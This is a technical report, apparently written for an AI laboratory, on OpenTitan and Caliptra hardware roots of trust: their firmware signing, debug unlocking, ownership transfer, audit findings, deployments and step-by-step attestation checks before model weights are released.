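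The specification describes four 8-byte slots for field entropy in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another, while the subsystem's reference fuse map has four 8-byte slots. An owner who fills only one 8-byte slot adds 64 secret bits. An attacker who had both the UDS and the key that decrypts the fuses could in principle try every possible value of those bits until one produced the chip's public key. Under CHIPS Alliance's threat model, cryptography weaker than 128 bits counts as no protection, so an owner should fill at least two 8-byte slots. Nobody can reset the fuses, so a second-hand buyer may find no empty slots.

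The laboratory usually doesn't install the chip itself, so to benefit from the LDevID it has to get the operator's list or accept a certificate that the operator has signed for the LDevID. Either way, it relies less on the factory and more on the operator. A laboratory that buys its own servers can keep the list itself, which is better.

### Who can sign new firmware

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and an owner. The fuses contain a hash of the vendor's list of public key hashes. The firmware image includes the full list and the public keys needed to verify the vendor's signatures. The ROM checks the list against the hash in the fuses, the keys against the list, and then the signatures.

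Each list can contain four ECC keys and either four ML-DSA keys or 32 keys for LMS, an older hash-based signature scheme. In version 2.1, the ROM requires the vendor and the owner each to provide a valid ECC signature and a valid ML-DSA or LMS signature. An attacker would therefore have to steal or break two of the vendor's keys to sign as the vendor.

Every key on the list has a revocation fuse. If a key is stolen, the vendor signs new firmware with another key and arranges for the stolen key's fuse to be set on chips in the field. The subsystem's fuse map has room for 16 key lists, so a vendor could replace its ECC key many times over a chip's life. As with OpenTitan, revocation protects a chip only once the fuse has been set on it.

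A version counter in the fuses lets Caliptra block old firmware with known flaws. The ROM rejects any image whose security version number is below the counter, even if its signatures are valid. The vendor can disable this check with another fuse, for example if a separate chip on the server board already prevents downgrades. The laboratory can detect that the check is disabled because Caliptra includes the setting in its measurements.

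Caliptra also gives each firmware version a different key for long-lived data:

```
K(highest version) = KDF( LDevID secret, life-cycle state, debug state )
K(n)               = KDF( K(n+1) )
```

Firmware with version number 7 receives K(7) and can calculate K(6) and below, but nobody can run the KDF backwards to get K(8). So even if an attacker starts old firmware, that firmware can't decrypt data that a newer version protected with its own key.

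The ROM checks the owner's signature using public keys contained in the firmware image. It compares the hash of these keys with an expected value supplied by the host chip, but if that value is blank, it accepts whatever owner keys the image contains. On a chip with no owner installed, a vendor could therefore generate an "owner" key, sign the firmware with it, and pass both the vendor and owner signature checks on its own.

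Assuming the hardware and ROM work as designed, who can run new Caliptra firmware depends on how the owner has installed its key. The last two rows use the ownership transfer described below.

| Owner's key | Vendor without the owner | Owner without the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Not installed | Yes | No |
| Hash in permanent fuses | No | No |
| Installed until the power goes off | Only after a power cycle | No |
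| Locked to the chip | Only after overriding the lock | No |

An owner can never run new Caliptra firmware alone, because the vendor must sign it too. Caliptra therefore keeps the safeguard of co-signing, which OpenTitan gives up, but owners have to wait for the vendor's signature.

The laboratory can tell which row applies from the certificate for Caliptra's first firmware stage. The certificate includes a hash covering the vendor's and owner's public keys, so a change of owner produces a different certificate. The table covers only Caliptra's own firmware. In passive mode, the vendor's rules determine what else may run on the host chip, and Caliptra only records what runs.

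### Unlocking a production chip for debugging

Caliptra lets a vendor debug a chip in Prod without sending it through the repair state. The fuses hold hashes for up to eight pairs of public keys, one pair for each level of access. Each pair has an ECC key and an ML-DSA key. When someone requests a level, the ROM returns the chip's identifier and a 48-byte random number. The requester signs the level, identifier and random number with both matching private keys. The ROM opens that level only if the public keys match the hash and both signatures are valid.

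The random number prevents reuse of an old authorization, and the identifier limits each authorization to one chip. The owner has no part in this procedure unless it holds the debug keys. The factory writes the key hashes in Manuf, so the vendor will normally have chosen the keys.

Caliptra erases its secrets when debugging is unlocked, and requires a cold start to lock it again. If the chip starts its firmware with debugging unlocked, the firmware's certificate carries a debug flag. The laboratory should reject any certificate with that flag. It should also ask who holds each of the eight key pairs and whether the host chip clears the memory that held the weights before debugging is unlocked.

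### Transferring ownership

An owner that writes its key hash into permanent fuses makes the chip hard to resell. Hillier and Zhang, both of NVIDIA, wrote an Open Compute Project specification for a more flexible method called device ownership transfer. The owner has a code key, which signs firmware, and a lock key, which controls changes of ownership. The owner can install the code key temporarily, until the power goes off, or lock both keys to the chip. It can also install the lock key alone, which prevents others from claiming the chip, but the chip then checks firmware with the vendor's keys.

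CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains how Caliptra does this with a few fuses and ordinary flash. The fuses form a counter that can only go up. An even number means that no owner has locked the chip, and an odd number means that one has. If the counter is at 0, locking works like this:

1. The server's management controller installs the owner's two public keys in temporary memory.
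2. The owner signs a lock command with its private lock key.
3. The chip derives a sealing key from a secret of its own and the number 1. It uses this key to calculate an HMAC over a record of the owner's keys, and saves both in flash.
4. The chip restarts and sets one fuse, which raises the counter to 1. At every later start, it accepts only a record sealed for that number.

To release the chip, the owner signs a challenge, and the chip raises the counter to 2. A saved copy of the old record is then useless, because the next lock will use the number 3. An attacker who erases the record while the chip is locked can stop the server from starting but can't take ownership.

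The owner can use a random number, the chip's identifier or a fixed value as the challenge. A random number is the safest. With a fixed value, anyone who records one unlock signature can reuse it on every chip with the same lock key and challenge.

The first person to reach an unclaimed chip can install an owner key without approval, so a thief could claim the chip during shipping. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk to avoid having to authorize every transfer in advance, and rely on attestation to reveal a wrong owner. The real owner would probably also notice, because its attempt to install a key would fail.

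The vendor can also remove an owner's lock with an override key, which CHIPS Alliance describes as the "highest privilege key in the system". Hillier and Zhang intend it for repairs, such as when an owner loses its lock key. The vendor may let owners disable the override when they lock a chip, but it doesn't have to. An operator that wants protection against the vendor should ask for this option, though a lost lock key could then make the chip unusable.

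After an override, the chip has no owner, and the vendor's signature is enough to run new firmware. Under the specification, any minimum firmware version set by the previous owner also returns to the vendor's baseline. The laboratory should therefore check the owner's key and the firmware version in every report, even for a chip it has accepted before. The method may not yet be available in its server, because the project is still implementing it, according to CHIPS Alliance's blog.

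### What the audits found

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra in August and September 2023, before the release of version 1.0. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the ROM and the two stages of firmware. They consulted the RTL when they needed to understand the hardware, but it wasn't formally part of the review. Kisliakov and colleagues reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

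One high-risk finding was in the ROM's firmware check. The ROM shared a hashing circuit with the host chip and didn't lock it properly. A malicious host could therefore make the ROM verify a clean image but load a different one, which would have let the host run unsigned code inside its own root of trust.

The other high-risk finding concerned a service that lets different parts of the host chip use keys that Caliptra derives. One part's request could change the key that signs for another part. The public key in an attestation certificate might then no longer match the signature on the report.

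The reviewers also criticized the defenses against fault injection. The ROM used random delays and counters to detect skipped function calls, but developers had to mark each function by hand and had missed some important ones. These defenses also didn't protect reads from fuses and registers. Kisliakov and colleagues recommended hardware sensors, which remain each vendor's responsibility.

They were more positive about the use of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. They found only one low-impact memory error, but didn't have time to review all of the hundreds of blocks in the firmware that bypass Rust's checks.

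The review states that the developers had correctly fixed every finding by October 13, 2023, although its table lists 25 as fixed and one informational finding as an accepted risk. The quick response is encouraging, but 30 person-days is a short time to review code that must not fail. The reviewers found one of the medium-risk problems only when they returned to check the fixes.

NCC Group carried out the review under S.A.F.E., an Open Compute Project program in which approved companies examine data-center hardware and publish summaries. NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* states that the company helped design the program. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* notes that S.A.F.E. deliberately sets no criteria for passing or failing. "Audited" therefore means that a competent company examined the product and reported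 its findings. The laboratory has to read those findings and check that they apply to the version in its server.

Less detail is available about later work. In its 2025 slides, CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's RTL, ROM and firmware as audited under S.A.F.E. but lists no findings, and it presents an audit of the MCU's development kit as a future plan. Microsoft mentions independent reviews and formal verification (mathematical proofs about the design) by outside firms. A May press release from Caspia Technologies (2026) gives some details of the company's own audit and also promotes its security-analysis product.

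A flaw published in August 2026 is more worrying for the laboratory than any of the 2023 findings because it can make attestation reports false. It affects updates that replace Caliptra's firmware while the host chip keeps running. *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, explains that the ROM didn't check where in memory the new firmware was stored. Malicious MCU firmware could let the ROM verify a good image, then alter that image before the ROM loaded it. Caliptra would run the altered code but still report the good image's hash.

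The entry rates the flaw as medium severity, partly because the attacker must already control the MCU's firmware and have access to suitable unprotected memory. But the MCU runs the vendor's code, and a vendor or an intruder who controlled it could use the flaw to bypass the owner's signature. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11835* lists ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 as affected. The RTL for version 2.1 came out in October 2025 (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), so some vendors may already have put an affected ROM into a chip design.

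A vendor can't fix the ROM in finished chips, but it might be able to protect them by blocking the MCU's access to the memory in question. The laboratory should ask for the exact ROM version and, if it is one of these two, for evidence that the vendor has blocked that access.

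## Where the chips are in use and who holds each role

The safeguards above help the laboratory only if its server contains one of these chips and the right parties hold the keys. Google has confirmed that Earl Grey is in Chromebooks and announced plans to use it in its data centers. A few smaller companies have named products that contain Caliptra. The companies that build and run most AI servers have published less about where they use either design. Companies rarely name the endorser or the code signers in their announcements.

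### Chromebooks

Google and lowRISC (2026) announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks with OpenTitan were on sale. The chip is Earl Grey, made by Nuvoton, and OpenTitan lists release 1.0.0 as its first production version. Neither named a laptop model, though the first was reportedly a Dell Chromebook 11. A researcher who wants a chip to take apart would therefore need to check that a particular laptop contains one before buying it.

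Chromebooks already had a Google security chip, and Nuvoton presented the new one as its next generation. In the press release reproduced in lowRISC's *Nuvoton Develops OpenTitan based Security Chip as Next Gen Security Solution* (2024), Nuvoton said the chip ensures that the laptop starts from a known good state with verified code. The chip is supposed to detect any tampering with the startup code before the operating system loads.

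Google's announcement doesn't name the firmware that runs on the chip after ROM_EXT. Google's earlier Chromebook security chips run firmware called Cr50 or, in a later generation, Ti50, so a version of Ti50 is a reasonable guess. The choice of firmware affects how much an outsider can review, because OpenTitan publishes reference firmware but a Chromebook may run owner software that isn't in the project's repository.

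Google is almost certainly the Silicon Owner, because someone has to sign the owner's software and Google maintains the rest of ChromeOS. Google hasn't said in its announcements whether it uses the fixed-owner mode or one that allows transfers. It promotes ownership transfer as a way for "you" to control your own update schedule, but "you" seems to mean companies that build products around the chip, since people who buy laptops don't normally have an update schedule for the security chip.

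The choice of mode makes little difference to that buyer. In the fixed-owner mode, nobody can take over the chip. In the others, Google would have to sign an unlock command for that specific chip, and it hasn't offered to do so in its announcements. A buyer can switch a Chromebook to developer mode and install another operating system. This changes what runs on the laptop's main processor, but the security chip still accepts only software signed with its owner's keys.

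The buyer of a ChromeOS device may be able to find out who endorsed its chip by reading the chip's certificate. The certificate isn't secret, but Google's firmware and ChromeOS may not let the buyer read it. Under OpenTitan's provisioning design, the issuer should be the Silicon Creator, which could be Nuvoton or Google. The chips in Google's servers may have a different endorser.

### Google's data centers

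In March 2026, Google was still getting the chip to work on its data-center hardware and expected to deploy it later in the year. By early December, there seemed to be no announcement that it had. OpenTitan's website describes its silicon as shipping in Chromebooks, and the March shipment is the last entry in the project's history. Google may have installed the chips without announcing it, but the laboratory shouldn't assume so. Any chips installed in 2026 would almost certainly be first-generation Earl Grey, because Google had only begun work on a successor in March.

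Google hasn't said what job the OpenTitan chip will do in a server. Google already uses a purpose-built security chip called Titan, which Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes as the root of trust for servers, network equipment and other data-center devices. When production of OpenTitan chips began, Google named Chromebooks and its cloud infrastructure as products that rely on a small dedicated security chip. OpenTitan will therefore probably take over Titan's job, at least in some new machines.

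Titan mainly serves Google, which uses it to identify and measure its own machines, so Google is both the owner and the verifier. If OpenTitan replaces Titan and is used the same way, customers will have Google's assurance that the checks took place but no signed report to examine.

Google doesn't rely on the chip alone. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a design meant to identify and isolate a compromised chip. If the machine stays in service, an attacker must still get past further barriers and compromise several credentials to reach other systems. These defenses also protect customers, who can't observe them working.

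Google's cloud customers can rent Confidential VMs, which are virtual machines that use a processor's security features to keep the host from reading their memory. All the supported configurations use AMD's SEV or Intel's TDX technology, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. A laboratory that rents a Confidential VM therefore relies on AMD's or Intel's hardware, whether or not the motherboard also contains an OpenTitan chip.

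The same is true of Google's TPU 8tx, which closely fits the laboratory's needs. The system, announced in November 2026, combines Google's AI accelerators with AMD processors. SEV checks each accelerator's identity and security configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. Google plans to let selected customers install the system in their own data centers, where a model's owner would run the weights on someone else's premises.

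TechRadar doesn't mention OpenTitan or Caliptra in its account and notes that key security details are still unpublished. The laboratory would want to know which root of trust gives the accelerator its identity and who endorses that identity. Google helped found Caliptra, so a TPU could plausibly contain a Caliptra block, but that history isn't evidence that this one does.

An OpenTitan chip on the motherboard could help a laboratory that already trusts Google by making it harder for an outsider to replace the server's firmware unnoticed. It adds very little protection from Google itself unless customers can get the chip's signed reports, its certificates and the expected measurements of ROM_EXT and the owner's software. Even then, a laboratory that wants that protection would need an endorser other than Google.

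### Rivos and the integrated design

Rivos was a start-up that designed server chips around RISC-V, an open instruction set. It used Darjeeling, OpenTitan's block for larger chips. In November 2023, lowRISC (2023) announced Darjeeling's first public release, which included contributions from Google, Winbond, Rivos, Giesecke+Devrient and zeroRISC. It also said that Earl Grey had taped out six months earlier, which supports the mid-2023 date for the tape-out.

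OpenTitan's datasheet describes Darjeeling as suitable for a whole chip, a whole server platform or a single chiplet (one of several pieces of silicon that a manufacturer combines in one package). In The Stack's *Commercial production of OpenTitan is a RISC-V landmark*, Rivos founder Mark Hayter explained that the OpenTitan block checks its own code first, then the chiplet layer above it, and that the chain of checks continues from there.

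In October 2025, Rivos announced that it had securely provisioned the OpenTitan block in its chip during production. OpenTitan's history lists this under the heading "Darjeeling tapeout", but a factory can provision only finished silicon, so the tapeout must have come earlier. OpenTitan also lists the announcement among its press coverage, with a title that begins "Rivos Collaborates", so at least one other organization probably took part, though OpenTitan doesn't name it.

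The announcement is evidence that a company other than Nuvoton has manufactured a chip from an OpenTitan design and given the chip an identity. It doesn't show how well the process protected against a dishonest employee, and Darjeeling needs further verification.

Rivos was already being sold when it made the announcement. Bloomberg's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort* (2025) reported on September 30 that Meta was buying the company, which was developing its own graphics processor. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly acquires startup Rivos* (2025) reported that a Meta vice president had apparently confirmed the purchase. Three days later, Meta's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), announced that Meta had signed a definitive agreement.

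Neither Meta nor Rivos seems to have said publicly what happened to the provisioned chips afterwards. If Meta took over the whole company, it presumably acquired the keys for endorsing the chips and signing their first code. Trust in a certificate issued in Rivos's name would then depend on how Meta guards those keys, even though the certificate itself would be unchanged. A relying party that trusts a small chip company should watch for changes in its ownership.

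If Meta uses the chips in its own data centers, it could be the Silicon Creator, Silicon Owner and verifier at once. That would suit Meta's internal needs, but an outside laboratory using one of those servers would have no independent party to vouch for the chip.

### Products with Caliptra

Microsoft's *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) reports "broad adoption and steady momentum" since version 1.0 but names no product. CHIPS Alliance lists ASPEED, Axiado, ScaleFlux, Marvell and Nuvoton among the members of Caliptra's community, but membership does not necessarily mean that a company's chips contain the Caliptra block.

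Axiado describes its use of Caliptra more clearly than any other manufacturer. It makes the Trusted Control/Compute Unit (TCU), a control and security chip for servers, and offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in this product family, so a buyer has to confirm that a particular TCU includes it. The TCU also has Axiado's own block, the Secure Vault, which handles secure startup, updates and recovery. Axiado says Caliptra measures the Secure Vault's firmware before the Secure Vault runs it.

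Because Caliptra 1.0 didn't authenticate its certificate requests, a laboratory that relies on a TCU's identity needs to know what protection Axiado added in the factory. Version 1.0 also lacks the post-quantum identity introduced in version 2. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the post-quantum accelerator accounts for 521,368 of the subsystem's 1,640,145 logic gates, or nearly a third.

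ASPEED's AST2700 is a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets operators run a server remotely. ServeTheHome, a trade publication, photographed a server module with the chip and reported that the chip includes Caliptra. The emulator QEMU has startup code that reads Caliptra's lists of firmware images for two revisions of the chip, A1 and A2. Engineers are evidently preparing software for the chip, but neither source shows that servers with it are on sale.

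ScaleFlux announced the FC5116 as the first controller for solid-state drives (SSDs) to include Caliptra, in a press release reproduced by TechPowerUp. The release doesn't show that drives with the controller have reached customers.

None of these three products is the processor or accelerator that would hold the laboratory's weights while the model runs. A report from Caliptra in a management controller describes that controller and its firmware. It could reveal that the firmware had been altered, which is valuable because the firmware has extensive control over the server, but it can't by itself establish what the accelerator is running.

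Other storage companies have helped design Caliptra but haven't named a drive that uses it. CHIPS Alliance says Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm worked with Microsoft and Google on L.O.C.K., a part of Caliptra 2.1 that manages the keys of self-encrypting drives. Marvell's membership doesn't establish whether its new SSD controller, the Bravera SC6, uses Caliptra. Marvell describes a dedicated security processor in the chip, which it expected to begin sampling in late 2026, but doesn't mention Caliptra.

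### What the four founding companies have confirmed

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA make or buy the chips that matter most for AI. CHIPS Alliance's presentation on Caliptra doesn't name a product from any of them. AMD and NVIDIA don't seem to have published a product page that names a chip that contains Caliptra.

The laboratory needs to ask about the design and the endorser separately, as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL switch system illustrates. According to NVIDIA's documents, each component in that system that signs reports keeps its identity key in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM. For each key, NVIDIA provides a certificate chain that ends at its own certificate authority. The laboratory can therefore identify NVIDIA as the endorser without knowing whether the internal root of trust is Caliptra or a private design.

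Microsoft widely uses a different security chip, the Azure Integrated HSM, which is easy to confuse with Caliptra. The HSM protects customers' keys inside each server, and Kelly reports that Microsoft was putting it into all new Azure servers in 2025. His overview of Azure's security architecture lists Caliptra beside the HSM, but the HSM's firmware comes from Project Cerberus, another root-of-trust project, according to Microsoft's *azihsm fw*.

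Microsoft promises in *Enforcing trust and transparency* that customers and regulators can cryptographically check the HSM's hardware, firmware and configuration. That is more than a customer gets from Titan, but the promise covers the HSM, not a Caliptra block in the processor or accelerator.

Caliptra 2.0 is unlikely to have been standard in the 2025 Azure fleet, although *Microsoft shows off custom silicon keeping Azure on lockdown*, a summary of press coverage, describes it that way. Kelly's slides don't support the claim, and the dates make it improbable. CHIPS Alliance's roadmap put the release of version 2.0 in April 2025, and a new chip usually takes much longer than the rest of that year to get from finished RTL to installed servers. Earl Grey took almost 33 months to get from its RTL freeze to a laptop on sale.

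### Commercial blocks that work with Caliptra

Some companies license designs that chip makers can build into their own chips. In September 2026, Rambus announced a version of its CryptoManager root of trust that supports the Caliptra specification. Design & Reuse's *Rambus Enhances Enterprise-Grade Security for Data Center and AI SoCs* reproduces the announcement. Rambus calls the product "production-ready", meaning that a chip maker can use the design, but it is not a finished chip.

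The Rambus block runs alongside an unmodified Caliptra core and handles communication between that core, the host processor and the rest of the chip. It adds its own protection against side-channel and fault attacks to Caliptra's side-channel countermeasures. A chip maker may get a stronger product this way than by designing the surrounding logic itself.

But the arrangement also puts a commercial block from Rambus between the published core and the components the core reports on. If that block passed false measurements to the core, Caliptra could sign them even though the core is unmodified. The laboratory would therefore need to add the Rambus block, its version and its firmware signer to the inventory.

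### The second generation of Earl Grey

Google and lowRISC are working on Earl Grey 2, a successor to the chip in Chromebooks. It will use ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM, a method for establishing a shared secret key that should resist quantum computers. Google plans to use these algorithms for secure boot and attestation. First-generation chips can already require a post-quantum signature on ROM_EXT, but they sign their attestation reports with elliptic-curve keys.

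OpenTitan says the new chip will be compatible with CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's set of approved algorithms. For signatures of this kind, CNSA 2.0 specifies ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA. The certificates would grow as they did in Caliptra. The keys and signatures in Earl Grey's chain of three certificates would go from a total of 384 bytes to 21,657.

The factory would have to transfer and store more data for each chip, but preparing the certificate authority is likely to be harder. The authority needs a new root key and an HSM that can sign with ML-DSA, and every relying party has to get the root's public key in a trustworthy way. If the authority signs the new certificates with an old elliptic-curve key, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the endorsement despite the chip's stronger keys.

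ML-KEM, which is designed to resist quantum computers, could help a factory that injects secrets into chips. An attacker who records an encrypted delivery today could keep it until a quantum computer can break the elliptic-curve encryption, then read the chip's secrets. The same risk applies when the laboratory sends its decryption key to a server. Signatures are less urgent in this respect, because a report forged with a future quantum computer can't affect a decision the laboratory has already made.

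The resistive RAM that replaces flash and fuses also changes provisioning, because it is normally rewritable. Life-cycle states and key revocations depend on bits that cannot be cleared once set, and in the new chip the memory controller presumably has to enforce this. A flaw in that logic could let an attacker return a finished chip to a test state, so it deserves especially careful review.

Earl Grey 2 will also have CHERI, a hardware feature that limits which memory each pointer in a program can reach. Many attacks exploit bugs that let a program read or write outside its intended memory, and CHERI can block that access. This should make bugs in ROM_EXT and the owner's software harder to exploit, but it won't stop someone who has a valid signing key.

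Fraunhofer AISEC has been a testing partner since June 2026, according to lowRISC's *Fraunhofer AISEC joins OpenTitan coalition as an official security testing partner* (2026). It will examine designs before and after tapeout, and mentions the early integration of post-quantum cryptography. Finding a weakness before tapeout lets the designers correct the RTL and ROM in every chip. Test results from the first generation won't automatically apply to the second, which has different memory, logic and manufacturing technology.

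OpenTitan's overview of its designs gives no production date for Earl Grey 2. If the chip takes as long as its predecessor to get from RTL freeze to a product, a freeze in December 2026 would lead to the first products around September 2029, though it may well go faster the second time. Until Earl Grey 2 ships, a relying party that needs post-quantum attestation can't get it from Earl Grey.

### Who holds each role

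"Probably" in the table marks an inference from the design or a company's position. "Not stated" means that the announcements and documents discussed here don't settle the question. The code signer signs the root of trust's own updatable firmware.

| Deployment | Design version | Manufacturer | Endorser | Code signer | Owner | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromebooks, on sale since March 2026 | Earl Grey 1.0.0 | Nuvoton; foundry not stated | Nuvoton or Google | ROM_EXT: not stated; owner's software: probably Google | Probably Google | Probably Google for remote checks |
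| Google data centers, planned for 2026 but unconfirmed | Probably Earl Grey 1.0.0 | Probably Nuvoton | Nuvoton or Google | ROM_EXT: not stated; owner's software: probably Google | Probably Google | Probably Google |
| Rivos server chip, provisioned by October 2025 | Based on Darjeeling; exact version not stated | Rivos; foundry not stated | Probably Rivos, now perhaps Meta | Probably Rivos, now perhaps Meta | Not stated | Not stated |
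| Axiado TCU, offered with Caliptra as an option | Caliptra 1.0 | Axiado; foundry not stated | Probably Axiado | Probably Axiado, with the owner | Probably the server's operator | Probably the server's operator |
| ASPEED AST2700, shown in a server module | Caliptra; version not stated | ASPEED; foundry not stated | Probably ASPEED | Probably ASPEED, with the owner | Probably the server's operator | Probably the server's operator |
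| ScaleFlux FC5116, announced | Caliptra; version not stated | ScaleFlux; foundry not stated | Probably ScaleFlux | Probably ScaleFlux, with the owner | Drive maker or server's operator | Probably the server's operator |

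## Verifying an attestation, step by step

Suppose the laboratory's server has an Earl Grey chip on its motherboard and a Caliptra block in its accelerator. Software on the server asks the laboratory's key server for the key to the weights. The key server should take these steps in order and stop if any of them fails:

1. Load the endorser's root key, which the laboratory obtained in advance by an independent route.
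2. Send a fresh random challenge.
3. Check every signature from the root key down to the key that signed the challenge.
4. Check that nobody has revoked any of the certificates.
5. Compare the code hashes, settings and life-cycle state with reference values.
6. Check that the signed answer includes the server's public key for this encrypted connection.
7. Encrypt the key to the weights with that public key and send it.

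### The root key and the challenge

A server usually sends its certificates along with its report. The laboratory must not take the root key from these certificates, because an attacker can make a complete set with all the right names in a few minutes. A root certificate is normally signed with its own key, but Richardson notes that this signature offers no cryptographic assurance and only detects accidental corruption. The laboratory should get the root key directly from the vendor and compare its hash over a second channel, such as a call to an employee it already knows.

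Richardson also lists what can go wrong with trust anchors stored in devices, and the same problems apply to the key server. An attacker might replace, remove or add an anchor. Adding one is probably the most attractive option, because genuine servers keep working and nobody has a reason to look. The laboratory should therefore require two people to approve any change to its list of anchors. This step determines whose endorsements the laboratory accepts, and it relies on the vendor and the laboratory's own administrators.

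The challenge can be 32 random bytes, which the key server accepts once and only for a minute or so. The chip's certificates are the same in every report and anyone can copy them, so only the final signature over the challenge protects against replay. A valid signature proves that somebody used the attestation key after the laboratory sent the challenge, provided nobody could have predicted the challenge and signed it earlier.

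The measurements describe the software the chip started, perhaps months before the signature, and an attacker may have taken control of that software since. DICE also derives the same keys from the same inputs, so an attestation key may stay the same after a restart. If an attacker exploits a bug in the owner's software and copies the key, they can answer challenges from another computer until the laboratory stops accepting the vulnerable version.

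### An OpenTitan chain from top to bottom

OpenTitan's attestation specification describes one certificate for the Creator Identity and one for the Owner Identity. The published code in OpenTitan's *dice.c* adds a certificate for ROM_EXT between them. This example uses the fields from the code, with invented values and shortened identifiers:

```
Creator's intermediate key signs the Creator Identity certificate:
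    key 3f..c2, four fuse hashes, debug flag = no
Key 3f..c2 signs the ROM_EXT certificate:
    key 81..0d, ROM_EXT hash, security version 7
Key 81..0d signs the Owner Identity certificate:
    key 5a..e9, BL0 hash, owner configuration hash,
    security version 12, debug flag = no
Key 5a..e9 signs a certificate for the attestation key
The attestation key signs the challenge
```

Each identifier is a 20-byte value calculated from a public key, and each certificate also contains its signer's identifier. The identifiers help put the certificates in order, but anyone can copy them, so the laboratory also has to check the signatures.

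The laboratory uses the root key to check the intermediate certificate, and the intermediate key to check the Creator Identity certificate. If both signatures are valid, somebody with access to the authority's key has endorsed 3f..c2. The laboratory still has to trust the authority and the factory companies that could have submitted a false request.

The four fuse hashes cover the creator's settings, the owner's settings, the code-signing keys and the state of each key slot. The last hash reflects the slots' state at the factory. If the SKU owner later revokes a stolen signing key, the certificate stays the same, so the laboratory can't use it to confirm that the chip has applied the revocation.

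Under OpenTitan's specification, the Creator Identity certificate also contains the device identifier and hashes of the ROM and ROM_EXT. The published code doesn't fill in these three fields. An altered ROM would still change the chip's keys, but if the authority endorsed the chip with that ROM already inside, the laboratory would see nothing unusual.

The signature on the ROM_EXT certificate proves that the holder of the Creator Identity key reported that ROM_EXT hash. To believe the hash, the laboratory has to assume that the silicon, the ROM and the immutable section of ROM_EXT work as published. To believe the hashes in the Owner Identity certificate, it also has to trust the Silicon Creator, whose updatable ROM_EXT code measures the owner's bootloader.

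The debug flag in the Creator Identity certificate shows whether the chip was in a state other than PROD or PROD_END during personalization. The debug flag in the Owner Identity certificate shows whether the owner signed BL0 with a development or test key, so the laboratory can use it to catch an owner who left a test key in the configuration of a production chip.

The owner chooses the format of the last certificate and writes BL0, the software that issues it, so the laboratory also has to trust BL0. Under Pigweed's profile, the keys derived at each stage should sign only certificates, and a separate attestation key should be used to sign responses to challenges. Otherwise an attacker could send the contents of a false certificate as a challenge and get a valid signature on it.

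The laboratory must also check each certificate's position in the chain. A malicious BL0 has key 5a..e9 and can use it to issue extra certificates with approved hashes of ROM_EXT and BL0. All the signatures would be valid, and a verifier that used the last hashes it found would accept the chain. The laboratory should take the ROM_EXT hash only from the certificate directly below the Creator Identity, and the BL0 hash only from the next one.

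An operator may be unwilling to send the full certificate chain. OpenTitan intends the Owner Identity certificate for the owner's infrastructure, partly for privacy, and suggests separate application identities for other services. If the laboratory gets only an application key, it may have to trust the operator's account of which chip and software the key belongs to. A contract for the server should therefore require the full chain.

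### Caliptra's chain

Caliptra's chain is similar, but has an extra identity that an owner can renew.

| Level | OpenTitan certificate and signer | Caliptra certificate and signer |
|---|---|---|
| Factory identity | Creator Identity; Creator's authority | IDevID; vendor's authority |
| Renewable identity | None | LDevID; IDevID key |
| First updatable code | ROM_EXT; Creator Identity key | AliasFMC; LDevID key |
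| Next code | Owner Identity; ROM_EXT-stage key | AliasRT; AliasFMC key |
| Answer to the challenge | Attestation key; Owner Identity key | DPE key; AliasRT key |

AliasFMC and AliasRT cover Caliptra's first and second firmware stages. The DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a service in the second stage, creates keys for the host chip and puts the host's measurements in the keys' certificates. It allows a key to be used only while those measurements match the current state. The answer to a challenge therefore also shows that the measurements are up to date with the state Caliptra has recorded.

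The AliasFMC certificate has readable flags for debugging and for chips that haven't reached production. One hash covers the vendor's and owner's public keys and seven settings, so the laboratory can't read these values directly. It has to calculate the expected hash from the values it would accept, and a mismatch won't show which value differs.

Caliptra can replace its second-stage firmware without a restart, so the laboratory also needs to know what ran earlier. A hardware register keeps a running hash:

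```
new value = H( old value | measurements of the firmware now starting )
```

CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a server that moved from version A to a flawed version B and then to C. Its register differs from that of a server that went straight from A to C. The server sends a log of its updates, and the laboratory recalculates the register's value from the log. While running, version B could have altered the host's measurements in ordinary memory, but it couldn't have erased the record of itself from the register. If B appears in the log, the laboratory should require a cold restart before releasing anything. An attacker who controls the MCU can defeat this check on chips with the ROM flaw published in August 2026.

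### A certificate authority or a registry

The chip can sign its own Creator Identity certificate, and the Silicon Creator can list that certificate in an online registry instead of running a certificate authority. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so the evidence that a chip is genuine is that its certificate appears in the registry.

OpenTitan's specification states that trusting the registry is "no different" from trusting the Creator's authority. This is correct about the main danger, since the operator of either can vouch for a key that is on a laptop rather than in a chip, but the two differ in other ways that matter to the laboratory.

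| | Certificate authority | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| False endorsement | One signature, which may leave no public trace | An entry, which others can find if they can read the whole registry |
| Proof of a false endorsement | The signed certificate | None after the operator deletes the entry, unless it signs its answers |
| Revoking one chip | The authority has to distribute revocation data | The operator deletes the entry |
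| During an outage | Signature checks still work | The laboratory can't check new chips |

Access is a more immediate problem. OpenTitan requires that only authenticated parties can add certificates to the registry, and that a Silicon Owner can use a secure connection to look up the chips transferred to it. It doesn't require that anyone else be able to look up chips. A laboratory that rents its server might therefore have to ask the operator to look up the chip, although the operator is one of the parties the laboratory wants to check. A certificate authority is better for this laboratory unless the registry is open to the public.

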